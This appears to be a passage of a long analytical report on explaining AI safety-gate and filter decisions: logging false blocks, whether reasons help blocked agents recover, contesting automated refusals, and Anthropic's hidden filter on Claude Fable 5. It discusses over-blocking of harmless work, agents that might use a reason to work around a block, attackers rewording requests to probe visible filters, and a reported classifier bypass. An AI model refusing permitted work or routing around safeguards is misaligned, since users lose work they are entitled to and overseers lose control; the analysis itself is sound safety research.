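where $p_i^0$ is the probability for the original request $i$ and $p_i^c$ is the probability after the deletion. A large fall suggests that the verdict depended on those phrases. They conclude that the gate does rely on the phrases it cites, but they ran this test only on requests that it was right to block. Developers most need to know whether the phrases are also faithful when the gate blocks a harmless request.

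They also warn that written reasoning may be unfaithful. Two people read ARBITER's reasoning on 200 requests and found that its comparison of the two cases agreed with the final verdict only about 85% of the time, so a developer would find that the reasoning didn't support the verdict for roughly one request in seven. Producing the reasoning also increased the gate's time per request from 0.07 to 0.66 seconds.

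Operators still need to control who reads these explanations, since attackers could study them too, as Kazemi Rad and colleagues warn.

### Telling a blocked agent why

A reason might help a blocked agent decide what to do next. When the Claude Code gate blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, it ends the session.

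Anthropic says that a false block usually leads to one retry, because the agent reconsiders and finds another way. This seems plausible, but the company doesn't report how often agents recover, or how often they would if they received a refusal without reasons.

*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. Its authors work for the company that makes the product they tested. They ran four AI models through 400 scenarios under each of four conditions, for 6,400 runs in total. The scenarios covered tasks such as bank transfers, email and system administration.

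| Condition | Runs with an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|
| No gate | 10.6% |
| Gate checks only what the agent writes | 8.1% |
| Gate checks each tool call before it runs | 7.7% |
| Gate checks each tool call and can return advice on revising the plan | 7.1% |

The paper's summary attributes a 33% reduction in unsafe actions to checking tool calls, but that figure includes the effect of giving advice. Checking the calls without giving advice reduced the rate of unsafe actions from 10.6% to 7.7%, or by about 27%, which is statistically significant ($p = 0.027$). Adding advice reduced the rate to 7.1%, a difference of about 10 runs in 1,600 that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.614$). For GPT-5.3, one of the four models, the rate was slightly higher with advice than without it.

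This is weak evidence that advice doesn't work, because the agents rarely used it. Verma and colleagues recorded only 31 attempts to revise a plan in the 1,600 runs with advice. Even if the advice had worked every time, it could hardly have reduced the overall rate by more than two percentage points.

None of the 31 revisions led to a different unsafe call, which is some reassurance for operators who worry that a reason will help an agent find another way to do the forbidden thing. But if the true rate were 9%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 31. The scenarios also don't show how an agent controlled by an attacker would use a reason.

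The study reports that gates didn't reduce the number of tasks the agents completed. The text gives a completion rate of about 70% under every condition, while one chart shows 34–38%. Both rates are fairly stable across conditions, but the discrepancy makes it hard to know what counted as completing a task.

Agents that received advice also got a chance to revise their plan. An agent might do better on a second attempt even if it knew only that the gate had blocked the first. To isolate the effect of the reason, the researchers would have needed to give some agents a second attempt after a refusal that gave no reason.

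They made roughly this comparison for written answers. They took 426 answers that had scored below 7 out of 10 on the company's safety and quality scale and let the models retry up to three times. The models brought 49.1% of the answers up to the pass mark without feedback and 60.3% with feedback on what was wrong. On a narrower scale that left out three criteria nearly all answers failed, the figures were 79.8% and 86.6%. Usefulness ratings barely differed.

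Feedback seems to help a model pass on a later attempt, but its answers may not have become safer. The company's own evaluator both wrote the feedback and decided which answers passed, so a model might have learned only what that evaluator accepts. The average final scores were also almost identical, at 6.72 without feedback and 6.71 with it.

An operator could measure how reasons affect agents. Whenever its gate blocked a call, it could randomly send the agent either a bare refusal or a refusal with a reason, and allow a retry in both cases. Suppose that after a harmless call is blocked, 60% of agents finish the task if they get a bare refusal and 80% if they also get a reason. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 80 false blocks in each group, or about 40,000 harmless calls in total at the Claude Code gate's rate of 40 false blocks per 10,000. The operator would also need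 to count how often agents in each group went on to do something unsafe.

The gate could also give a reason without blocking anything. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe a guard model that labels a user's request as harmful or harmless and writes a short explanation. If the guard model flags the request, the system adds the explanation to it and passes both to the main model, which decides how to respond. A mistaken warning then does less harm than a mistaken block, because the main model can still answer.

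Huang and colleagues report that this reduces unnecessary refusals and adds only 2–10% to total response time at realistic rates of harmful requests. However, they studied requests to chatbots. For an agent that can delete files or send money, advice is a weaker safeguard than a block because the agent can ignore it. An operator could use advice for actions that are easy to undo and keep blocks for the rest.

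### Debugging forty false blocks

The Claude Code results suggest a realistic debugging problem. Suppose a software company runs a similar gate with the same false positive rate of 0.4%. Over 10,000 harmless calls, the gate wrongly blocks about 40, and in the same period it rightly blocks 20 dangerous calls. Only the 0.4% rate is not invented.

If the log contains only verdicts, the developer can see that the gate blocked 60 calls and compare this with last month, but she can't tell which blocks were wrong or what caused them. If the log also contains the calls, she can read all 60 and identify the 40 harmless ones. She may notice that many involve downloaded code, but several rules could apply to the same command, so she still can't tell which rule blocked it. She can do little except make the whole gate more lenient, which would probably let through more dangerous calls too.

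Reason categories narrow the search for the cause of false blocks. The default policy for Claude Code has more than 20 block rules in four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting things the agent has no basis to trust, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. Suppose the developer's gate uses the same groups, and 29 of the 40 false blocks fall under misplaced trust. She now knows which group to examine but not which rule, because the group includes rules about outside code, stored passwords and unfamiliar online services.

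The next step is to log the exact rule and the policy version. She finds that one rule against running code from outside sources caused 24 of the false blocks. All 24 occurred after version 12 replaced version 11, halfway through the period. If the change had made no difference, the chance of all 24 falling in the second half would be about one in 17 million. She compares the two versions and finds that someone accidentally removed the company's own code library from the list of trusted sources, so the gate has been treating her colleagues' code as outside code.

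If the list had never included the library, comparing versions would reveal nothing, and the gate's reasoning would be more useful. If the stated reason is that the code came from an unrecognised organisation, the developer knows to check the list. If the stated reason is that the command deletes files, when it actually copies them, the list is probably fine and the guard model has misread the command. These faults produce the same verdict and could produce the same reason category, but they need different repairs.

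The reasoning may be unfaithful, so she should treat it as a lead. She can add the library to the list and rerun the 24 calls. If they pass, she has found a repair that works, whether or not the gate's reasoning was faithful. A refused customer can't check a reason this way because she can't change the policy and rerun her claim.

The repair leaves 16 false blocks and cuts the false positive rate from 0.4% to 0.16%. Further progress would be slower. If those 16 blocks are spread over 20 or so rules, most rules have caused one or none, and the developer would need many more calls to see another pattern.

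She also has to check that the repair doesn't let through dangerous calls that the gate used to block. She can rerun the 20 rightly blocked calls, along with any other dangerous examples she has. But a set of 52 examples, like Anthropic's, would average only two or three per rule across 20 rules, so she should write more tests for the rule she changed, such as calls that run code from sources with names similar to the company's.

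To estimate how many dangerous calls the gate allowed, she needs to review a sample of allowed calls, because a record of blocked calls doesn't include them. If her gate has two stages like Anthropic's, she could start with the calls that the first stage would have blocked but the second, reasoning stage allowed. In this example, these would include about 810 harmless calls, plus any dangerous ones that the second stage wrongly allowed. She can find them only if the log keeps the first stage's answer as well as the final verdict.

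### What the log should contain

The developer could find the fault because the log connected each verdict to a call, a rule and a policy version. A log that also supports the other checks described here would need the following fields.

| Field | What it lets the operator do |
|---|---|
| Time, session and a unique number for the call | Put events in order and find a disputed verdict |
| The call, and the other information the gate used | Judge whether the verdict was right and run the call again |
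| The answer at each stage, with any score and threshold | See which stage caused a false block or released a dangerous call |
| Reason category and exact rule | Count errors by cause |
| Versions of the policy, the guard model and their settings | Link a change in errors to a change in the gate |
| Any written reasoning or cited phrases, marked as model output | Get leads on why a rule was applied |
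| Any exception or approval, and whether it came from a person or an automatic rule | Distinguish calls that someone checked from calls that nobody did |
| The message sent to the agent, and what the agent did next | Measure whether reasons help agents recover |
| The result of any later review, and who carried it out | Calculate error rates and build a set of test cases |

The entry about exceptions is easy to overlook. Most gates need exceptions, or they would block too much ordinary work. But if the log records only "allowed", a call that a person read and approved looks the same as one that skipped the check because of a setting from last year. The operator could overestimate how many calls people review.

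Some gates, like REALGUARD, produce explanations only on request. To properly explain an old verdict from a gate like this, the operator needs the conversation and copies of the gate and the explainer from that time. An operator that can't store old models could instead generate and save an explanation whenever the gate blocks something, since blocks are usually a small share of all verdicts.

Logged commands and conversations can contain passwords, medical details or company secrets, and anyone who stole the log would also learn a good deal about the policy. The operator can limit who reads the log, delete old entries and hide passwords before saving an entry. But if the gate blocked a call because it contained a password, hiding the password completely could make the block impossible to explain. Replacing it with a label such as "password removed" still shows that the call contained one.

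## What people need in order to contest a decision

A customer whose claim is refused usually can't see the gate's log. She has to persuade someone to look at the claim again using only the shop's message and her own papers.

### Triggering a review and overturning a decision

Huang and Grote's triggering standard for contesting a decision requires only information that shows a serious possibility of error, while overturning the decision requires more.

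Suppose the shop tells a customer that it refused her claim for broken headphones because she had made five returns without a receipt. If she has receipts for four of those returns, she has enough to trigger a review. The receipts show that the shop's reason was wrong, but to get her money she may also need to show that the headphones arrived broken. The courier's photograph of the crushed box could prove this.

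How much a customer needs to know also depends on the shop's complaints procedure. If an employee reviews every complaint, the verdict alone is enough to get a review. If the shop reviews only complaints that identify a specific mistake, a customer who has only the verdict has little chance of a review, since she doesn't know what to look for. A shop with good grounds for withholding reasons could therefore make up for some of the harm by reviewing claims on request, although cheats would request reviews too.

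Huang and Grote point out that the burden of proof falls on the customer who contests a decision. The operator has to show that its model is reliable overall, but the customer has to find the error in her own case. The operator may not want her to find it, because an admitted error can damage trust or lead to legal claims. Huang and Grote assume the decision is fully automated. If an employee makes the final decision with the help of a risk score, the customer would also need to know how the employee used the score.

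### The original case for counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) did much to popularize counterfactual explanations, which ideally describe the smallest change that would have produced the result a person wanted. In the paper's main example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000.

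Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time. They argued that counterfactuals could serve all three aims without explaining a model's internals, which may contain millions of interacting variables. Operators could also keep most of their methods secret. They wanted operators to give counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even where the law didn't require it.

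The secrecy argument is weaker now because Otto and colleagues showed that one counterfactual can reveal an entire linear rule. Huang and Grote question whether counterfactuals help people contest decisions. They go through the ways a decision can be wrong and ask whether a counterfactual would help the person notice each one.

### Errors that a counterfactual can expose

Counterfactual explanations are most promising in discrimination cases, where "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough on its own to challenge a decision. Other cases need more evidence. Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder, was the subject of a lawsuit over hiring software that used personality tests. His case depended on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview if he had not scored badly on the test. But he also had to show that his illness explained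 the score and had little bearing on the job, and he had reports from earlier jobs to support this. Another applicant could receive the same counterfactual but have no such reports.

The applicant also needs the right counterfactual. Huang and Grote imagine a model that rejects a woman who isn't white. It would still have rejected her if she had been white or if she had been a man, but would have accepted her if she had been both. Testing each characteristic separately would miss this. With $n$ characteristics that each have one alternative, there are $2^n - 1$ combinations of changes to test, which is 7 for three characteristics and 31 for five.

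Counterfactuals are less reliable when the data are wrong. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts are too high relative to her income. Suppose the bank's limit is 40%. She earns 5,000 a month and pays 1,500 towards her debts, so her true ratio is 30%. But the bank's file still includes a loan that she has paid off, so the bank calculates her payments as 2,500 and her ratio as 50%. If the bank says "we would have approved you with a ratio of 40%", she can calculate her own ratio and see the mistake. The bank could also say "we would have approved you if you earned 1,250 more a month". This is true too, but it would probably lead her to look for a better-paid job instead of checking the bank's data.

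Likewise, if the bank has the right figures but uses the wrong formula, a counterfactual about the ratio could reveal the problem, while one about income probably wouldn't. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank ask her to confirm the information it holds. She would then notice the old loan, but she would notice the wrong formula only if the bank also showed her the ratio it had calculated.

A model can be accurate for most people and wrong about one person. Huang and Grote describe a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a man named Yaojun. It would not have made this prediction if he weren't vegan. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood condition that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual shows him which pattern the model relied on, and he can argue that it doesn't apply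 to him if he knows how diet, iron and fatigue are connected.

A badly chosen prediction target is harder to expose. Some health systems have predicted patients' costs when they wanted to know patients' needs. Huang and Grote treat this as a question of whether anyone should use the model at all, not as a ground for contesting one decision. Suppose the refund gate predicts which customers will be unprofitable instead of which claims are dishonest. The explanation "We would have paid if you had made fewer returns" would be true under either target, so a customer couldn't tell which one the shop had chosen, though an auditor with access to the development records could.

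### Letting people choose the questions

Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. Behm could ask what would have happened if he had scored better on the test, and then if he had been of another race. The employer could no longer choose the one explanation that suited it. Applicants could also use facts about themselves that only they know.

Answering questions like these leaks information about the policy. Suppose the shop allows three questions after each refusal. A cheat looking for a secret price limit could make a claim that is certain to fail, then use the questions to halve the possible range three times. The cheat could get within 10 euros of the limit in four claims, compared with ten using verdicts alone.

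The shop could reduce this leakage by restricting which facts customers can change in their questions. It could answer questions about age, sex and home region but not about prices or the number of returns. Customers could then test for discrimination, and a cheat would learn little useful unless he could open accounts with false details. Customers would need another way to find errors in the number of returns, such as a copy of their records.

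A customer with three questions can test only three of the 31 possible combinations of changes to five characteristics. She might do better to change all five at once. If the verdict changes, she has good grounds for a review. If it doesn't, she still can't rule out discrimination, because the effects of the changes may have cancelled each other out.

A person contesting a decision may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own habits better than anyone but can't tell which ones matter. They suggest giving people a case worker who knows the law, the model and earlier disputes. That would be expensive, and they leave open how much cost is acceptable. The expense would be easier to justify for a decision about a mortgage than for one about a pair of headphones.

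### What a refused customer can argue

Suppose a customer's headphones arrived broken, but the shop refused her a refund because it had recorded another customer's returns under her name. She can make a more precise complaint if the shop tells her more about why it refused.

| What she receives | What she can argue | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "They were broken, and here is a photo." | Why the shop refused |
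| Reason category: return history | "I have made only one return, so please check my record." | Whether the record is wrong or the rule is strict |
| Case-specific reason: five returns without a receipt, limit four | "I have made one. Show me the other four." | Where the other four came from |
| Copy of the data used | "Four of these orders went to an address where I have never lived." | Whether the gate used the data correctly |

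If the gate gives her only a verdict, she can argue only about the headphones. A reviewer who looks at her photo might then overlook the false record, and the gate could refuse her again next time. With the copy of her data, she can get the record corrected.

Even if a customer's records are correct, a copy of them might not be enough for her to contest a decision. Suppose they list three returns, but a programming error makes the shop's AI gate count two of them twice. She would see nothing wrong with the list. If the shop also told her that the gate had counted five returns, she could see that the numbers didn't match.

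A verdict alone can be enough for a person to contest a decision if the rule is public and she knows which of her details might break it. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) mentions Lance Brown Eyes, whose Facebook account was suspended while the company had a "real name" policy. He had a good idea of what had gone wrong, whereas a customer refused because of a secret risk score does not.

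Even with a full explanation, the customer may not know whether the shop followed its own rules. Aler Tubella and colleagues therefore want operators to specify precisely, in advance, what the system must do. For the refund gate, a requirement might be "count each return once, and only if it came from this customer's account". The customer could then contest a decision by asking for it to be checked against those requirements, without having to diagnose the fault herself. The researchers expect this to work best where the rules are clear and depend little on outside facts.

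### Explanations and perceived fairness

An explanation could make people feel more fairly treated, make them more or less likely to appeal, or help them win appeals that they deserve to win. It could have one of these effects without the others. Much of the evidence comes from Reddit, a discussion site where volunteer moderators run separate communities and remove posts that break the rules. Only some moderators explain their removals.

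In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after one of their posts was removed. About 60% disagreed that the removal was fair, and 37% didn't understand why it had happened. About 42% hadn't noticed the removal until they got the survey invitation, because Reddit didn't automatically notify them. Respondents were mostly male and under 25, and 61% were in the United States.

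About 40% of respondents said that they had received an explanation. They were more likely to consider the removal fair, with a standardised coefficient of 0.384 after adjustment for age, education, gender and history on the site. They were also more likely to say that they would post again, but this link was much weaker (0.088). The survey can't show that the explanations caused either difference, because moderators who explain their decisions may also write clearer rules or make fewer mistakes.

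Among the people Jhaver and colleagues surveyed, those who had read the community's rules before posting were less likely to consider the removal of their post fair (coefficient −0.314). The paper's results table and discussion both report this negative link, although its abstract suggests the opposite. Some respondents complained that moderators had removed posts that complied with the rules. If they were right, their sense of unfairness was justified, and an explanation that persuaded them the removal was fair would not have helped them. The researchers couldn't check this because, as outsiders, they couldn't judge whether each removal was legitimate.

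Other studies looked at what people did afterwards. A companion study by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert sampled 32 million Reddit posts, according to the abstract copied in the forum post *Transparency in moderation really matters*. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) says the study found that users tended to post better in a community after receiving explanations there. Liangfei Qiu and a co-author studied about 10,000 users and 99,000 posts. UF Warrington College of Business reports that they found people broke fewer rules after a removal, especially when they received an explanation.

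The wording and sender of an explanation may also matter. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They built the dataset from moderators' removal messages, so they could compare different kinds of explanation but learn little about the effect of giving none. Users were less likely to cut back sharply on posting after messages from bots than after messages from human moderators or shared team accounts. More elaborate explanations were associated with less repeated rule-breaking in routine cases, but could backfire for serious violations. Only 33 of the 480 such effects they tested remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

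Some of these differences may reflect the cases that each kind of moderator handles, because moderators did not receive cases at random. Zhou and colleagues count people as compliant if they keep posting at roughly their old rate and moderators rarely remove their later posts. This also limits the measure's use for studying how people contest decisions, because someone who wrongly lost a post, gave up on it and carried on would count as a success.

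### Deciding to appeal

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many of them had trouble doing so. Platforms often gave no instructions for starting an appeal, and some users never received a response. Some platforms had no review process at all, so even a good explanation would have done little to help their users contest a decision.

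Offering an appeal may not make people feel better about the decision. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes a large online experiment that tested several ways of appealing against automated moderation. None of them improved people's views of the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or their sense of control, compared with having no appeal. Appeals can still be useful, because a successful one can restore someone's post or account even if her opinion of the company doesn't improve.

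Vaccaro and colleagues also read the appeals that participants wrote. People disputed the decision itself, but they also objected to automation, inconsistent treatment, and the goal of moderating content. A reason such as "your post contained a banned word" lets someone argue that it didn't, but doesn't help much if their complaint is that a machine shouldn't be judging posts.

Organisations disagree about what contesting a decision should involve. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions on proposed Australian AI ethics principles, one of which was that people should be able to challenge an algorithm's use or output. The companies, academics, public bodies, community groups and individuals who responded broadly agreed that the purpose of contesting was to protect individuals, and that challenging an algorithm's decision required the same processes as challenging a person's. They also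 wanted decision-makers to settle which decisions people could contest and to make the process accessible. Most submissions came from academia and the private sector, so they may not reflect the views of the people most affected by these decisions.

### Whether experts could use the explanations

European data protection law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in that law whether common explanation methods would help a bank customer exercise this right. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine valid questionnaires, and interviewed six people. Participants took the role of a bank's legal adviser and judged explanations for two refused loans. The model had correctly predicted a high risk for one customer and wrongly for the other.

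The experts mostly found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. A chart of the factors that mattered most across all customers did badly because it contained nothing about the individual customer's case. Counterfactuals did somewhat better. In a small majority of answers, the experts rated one type suitable for contesting the refusal, but they considered it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert remarked that customers could contest a decision even if they didn't understand the explanation, because it would show them where to inquire further, a view that fits the triggering standard.

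Their answers hardly differed between the correct refusal and the wrong one, and several said they would need the same information about the model in either case. The sample was very small, and State and colleagues don't claim that the results generalize. They also didn't ask any customers to contest a refusal, so the study can't show which explanation would have helped the wrongly refused customer get her loan.

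### Explanations that placate

An explanation might make people accept a decision that they should have challenged. One expert said that a counterfactual "seems great to make a customer happy", because she could use it to improve her chances and apply again. But she said it did not help her assess whether the bank had discriminated against her. Similarly, the higher fairness ratings and better behaviour in the Reddit results could come from people who had been wrongly moderated and stopped objecting.

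When the shop is right to refuse a claim, an explanation that persuades the customer to accept the refusal saves everyone time. The same message is a problem when it also persuades customers whom the shop wrongly refused. As an invented example, suppose the shop refuses 200 claims, half of them honest, and tries three messages.

| Message | Customers who consider the refusal fair | Honest customers who appeal | Honest customers paid | Dishonest customers paid |
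|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 40 | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Friendly note about fighting fraud | 90 | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| Copy of the records used | 60 | 50 | 40 | 6 |

A shop that measured only perceived fairness would choose the friendly note, even though it leaves 95 of the 100 honest customers without their money. Giving customers a copy of the records leaves 60 without it. Compared with the bare verdict, the shop then pays 30 more honest customers but also three more dishonest ones, and it has to weigh one against the other.

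A customer can check an explanation that cites records against what she knows, but she can't check a statement that the shop takes fraud seriously. This difference also suggests a way to test whether an explanation merely placates people. A useful explanation should make them more willing to accept correct refusals and less willing to accept wrong ones, so researchers need to know which refusals were wrong before they ask people how fair the decision felt.

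The shop could test this by sending each refused customer one of the three messages at random. It would need to record who appealed and who won, then investigate a sample of claims using evidence that neither side can easily fake, such as the courier's records. The sample would have to include customers who never appealed, because the complaints file won't show honest customers who read a soothing message and gave up.

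## What AI providers tell users when a safety filter blocks them

People can't complain about a gate if they don't know it acted on their request. In June 2026, Anthropic released an AI model with a safety filter that users weren't meant to notice, then stopped hiding it about a day later. The company explained why it had hidden the filter and what problems it expected once users could see it.

### A filter that users couldn't see

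Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June. It is the public version of Mythos 5, a model Anthropic gives only to vetted partners because its skills in cybersecurity and biology could help attackers. Fable 5 therefore has extra guard models, which Anthropic calls classifiers, to detect requests in those fields. When a classifier flagged a request in the Claude apps, an older and less capable model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

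Anthropic treated requests for help building frontier language models differently. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original wording from Fable 5's system card, a document on the model's tests and safeguards. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers worse without telling the user. It could do this by altering the prompt, adding numbers to the model's internal state to steer its behaviour, or lightly retraining the model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

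For those organisations, the share could be much higher. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic and received all the weakened answers, the filter would affect 30% of their requests. If they sent 1% of traffic, it would affect 3%. The estimate also counts both the people Anthropic wanted to hinder and anyone the filter caught by mistake, so it isn't an error rate.

A weakened answer can do more harm than a refusal. An engineer who gets a refusal can ask a colleague or try another model. If she instead gets a subtly worse design for a training system, she may build it and then spend days looking for a mistake in her own work.

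### Why Anthropic hid it

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for using an invisible safeguard. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

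Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains the argument for not notifying users. If users see a notice whenever the filter fires, an attacker can keep rewording his request until the notice stops appearing. To stop him, Anthropic has to block a wide range of similar requests, many of them harmless. If he can't tell which wording worked, Anthropic can block only requests close to the ones it worries about.

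How much this helps depends on how well he can recognise a weakened answer. Suppose he judges correctly 80% of the time, whether or not the filter has acted. Each attempt then gives him at most $1 - H(0.2)$, or about 0.28 bits, by the formula for unreliable verdicts, compared with up to one bit from a visible notice. He therefore needs about 3.6 times as many attempts. That is an obstacle, but a company building a frontier model can run the code it receives, measure the results and compare them with another model's answers. A student with one question can't do much of this, so the filter would have been easiest to detect for the people it was aimed at.

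### What the critics objected to

Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the backlash began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a fear that the restrictions, and especially the secrecy, would hinder academic research.

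Some of these complaints concerned the restriction itself, which a notice would not remove. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic may restrict this kind of work, but he objects to how secrecy affects everyone else. A secret filter that affects 0.03% of requests could make people suspicious about 3% of them. He thinks this would be much worse than openly switching models for 0.3% of requests.

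Suppose 5% of answers to machine-learning questions are poor for ordinary reasons, and the filter spoils another 0.3%. A researcher who blamed the filter for a poor answer would be right only about 6% of the time, but she could not rule it out as the cause of any poor answer.

Mowshowitz also points out that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see, often through training whose effects the company doesn't fully understand. In this case, though, Anthropic's software had already identified the request, so telling the user would have been easy.

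Anthropic described the restriction on page 13 of the model's system card, although Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that the company had left it out of the documentation. Anyone who read that page could learn that some answers would be weaker, but no user could find out which ones.

### What happened after the reversal

By 10 June, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the filter visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The next day, it revised its *System Card* (2026), replacing the description of the hidden filter and recording the change in a list of corrections.

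On 12 June, soon after the new arrangement began, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to the model. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

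Anthropic's argument predicts roughly this sequence, in which people probe a visible filter and the company widens it. But it isn't clear that the notices helped the Amazon researchers. Anthropic also says the researchers' technique unlocked only routine defensive work, which less capable models could also do.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, because it wanted to release the model before it had a precise classifier. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. The filter stayed visible throughout, so some of its original breadth came from haste rather than from the need to withstand probing. Anthropic might have been able to narrow the frontier-model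 filter in the same way with a few more weeks.

The 85% figure doesn't show how many mistakes remain. Suppose 1,000 biology requests triggered the old filter, 900 of them harmless, and 150 of the 1,000 trigger the new one. If the new filter still catches all 100 risky requests, it wrongly blocks 50 harmless ones. If it misses 20 of the risky requests, it wrongly blocks 70 harmless ones. Blocks fall by 85% in both cases. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter generally still fires on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate.

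It also doesn't give a figure showing whether making the frontier-model filter visible led to more false positives. One user commenting on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while he was checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. He said Opus 4.8's work was good enough that he wouldn't have noticed the switch if he hadn't been told. By September, Anthropic listed this filter among those with its lowest false positive rates, so any increase may have been temporary or small.

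Visible switching also lets outsiders estimate how often the filters act. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the filters handed to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If those two groups make up the whole test, the filters diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. If the switching had been hidden, the testers would have seen only the lower combined score.

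### What the Claude API returns

Developers reach Claude through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model. A 13 May 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* warned developers that a refusal by the company's classifiers came with no additional message. The software received only a marker for "refusal", without a reason, and the developer had to decide what to tell the user.

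That page seems to have been out of date. On 10 April, Anthropic's *Class*, a reference page for its Ruby programming library, already listed two more fields, one for the policy category behind the refusal and one for an explanation in ordinary language. Anthropic had therefore designed the fields about two months before it released Fable 5, although their presence in the library doesn't prove that the API was filling them in. The June reversal extended an existing practice to a filter that Anthropic had exempted. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the newer version of the documentation, refusals on every model now include these details.

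Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories of refusal: cybersecurity, biology, frontier-model development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a general category for other harms. In its example, the category is "cyber" and the explanation is "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Both fields are null (empty) if the refusal doesn't fit a named category. The document tells developers to treat this as a normal result, so some refusals will still come without a reason.

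The API also marks refusals by a classifier, which distinguishes them from refusals that Claude writes itself as ordinary text. That removes the ambiguity that Casper and colleagues complained about, at least for Claude. But developers have to check for the marker, because the API returns a classifier's refusal as a successful response, and software that counts only errors will miss it.

### What a developer can do with one sentence

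Suppose a developer runs an assistant for IT departments, and a request to summarise 16 files comes back with the example explanation. She knows the problem concerns cybersecurity, so she can give her customer a sensible explanation, count refusals by category and send the request to another model. But she doesn't know what caused the refusal. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so the cause may be something the user didn't type.

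If one file is enough to trigger the filter, she can find it in four tests by sending half the files, checking whether the refusal comes back, and continuing to halve. She would then know which file to leave out, but not which rule it broke or whether a small edit would help. If the refusal depends on a combination of files, the search will take longer. By comparison, the Claude Code gate sends a blocked agent the reason for the block.

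Naming the category reveals little. There are seven possible outputs (five refusal categories, a refusal without a category, and an ordinary answer), so knowing which one occurred provides at most about 2.8 bits per request. An attacker writing malware usually learns much less, because he already knows that his request is about cybersecurity. The category is most informative to people who didn't expect a refusal in that area, and they are more likely to be honest.

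The same sentence is a poor basis for contesting a refusal unless the mistake is obvious. If the filter labels a soup recipe as a cyber risk, the category alone meets Huang and Grote's standard for triggering a review. It is harder to contest a refusal over a tool that lists the open connections on a company's own network. Like most security software, the tool could enable cyber harm, so the explanation is true whether or not the refusal is sensible. The explanation also contains no detail the user could check, such as "five returns without a receipt".

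Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Even proof that a request was harmless therefore might not show that the filter malfunctioned. If a network administrator's harmless request falls inside the margin, blocking it is a false positive, but the filter has worked as Anthropic intended. Her objection is to how wide the margin is, and an explanation of her own case won't help her much in disputing that.

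Refusals for extracting the model's internal reasoning are easier to fix. Anthropic doesn't want users to copy out this reasoning because others could use it to train competing models. Its public documentation lists common causes, such as asking Claude to fill in a "thinking" section before it answers, and suggests asking for a short explanation or a summary instead. With that documentation, a developer who receives only the category label can look for such wording and remove it.

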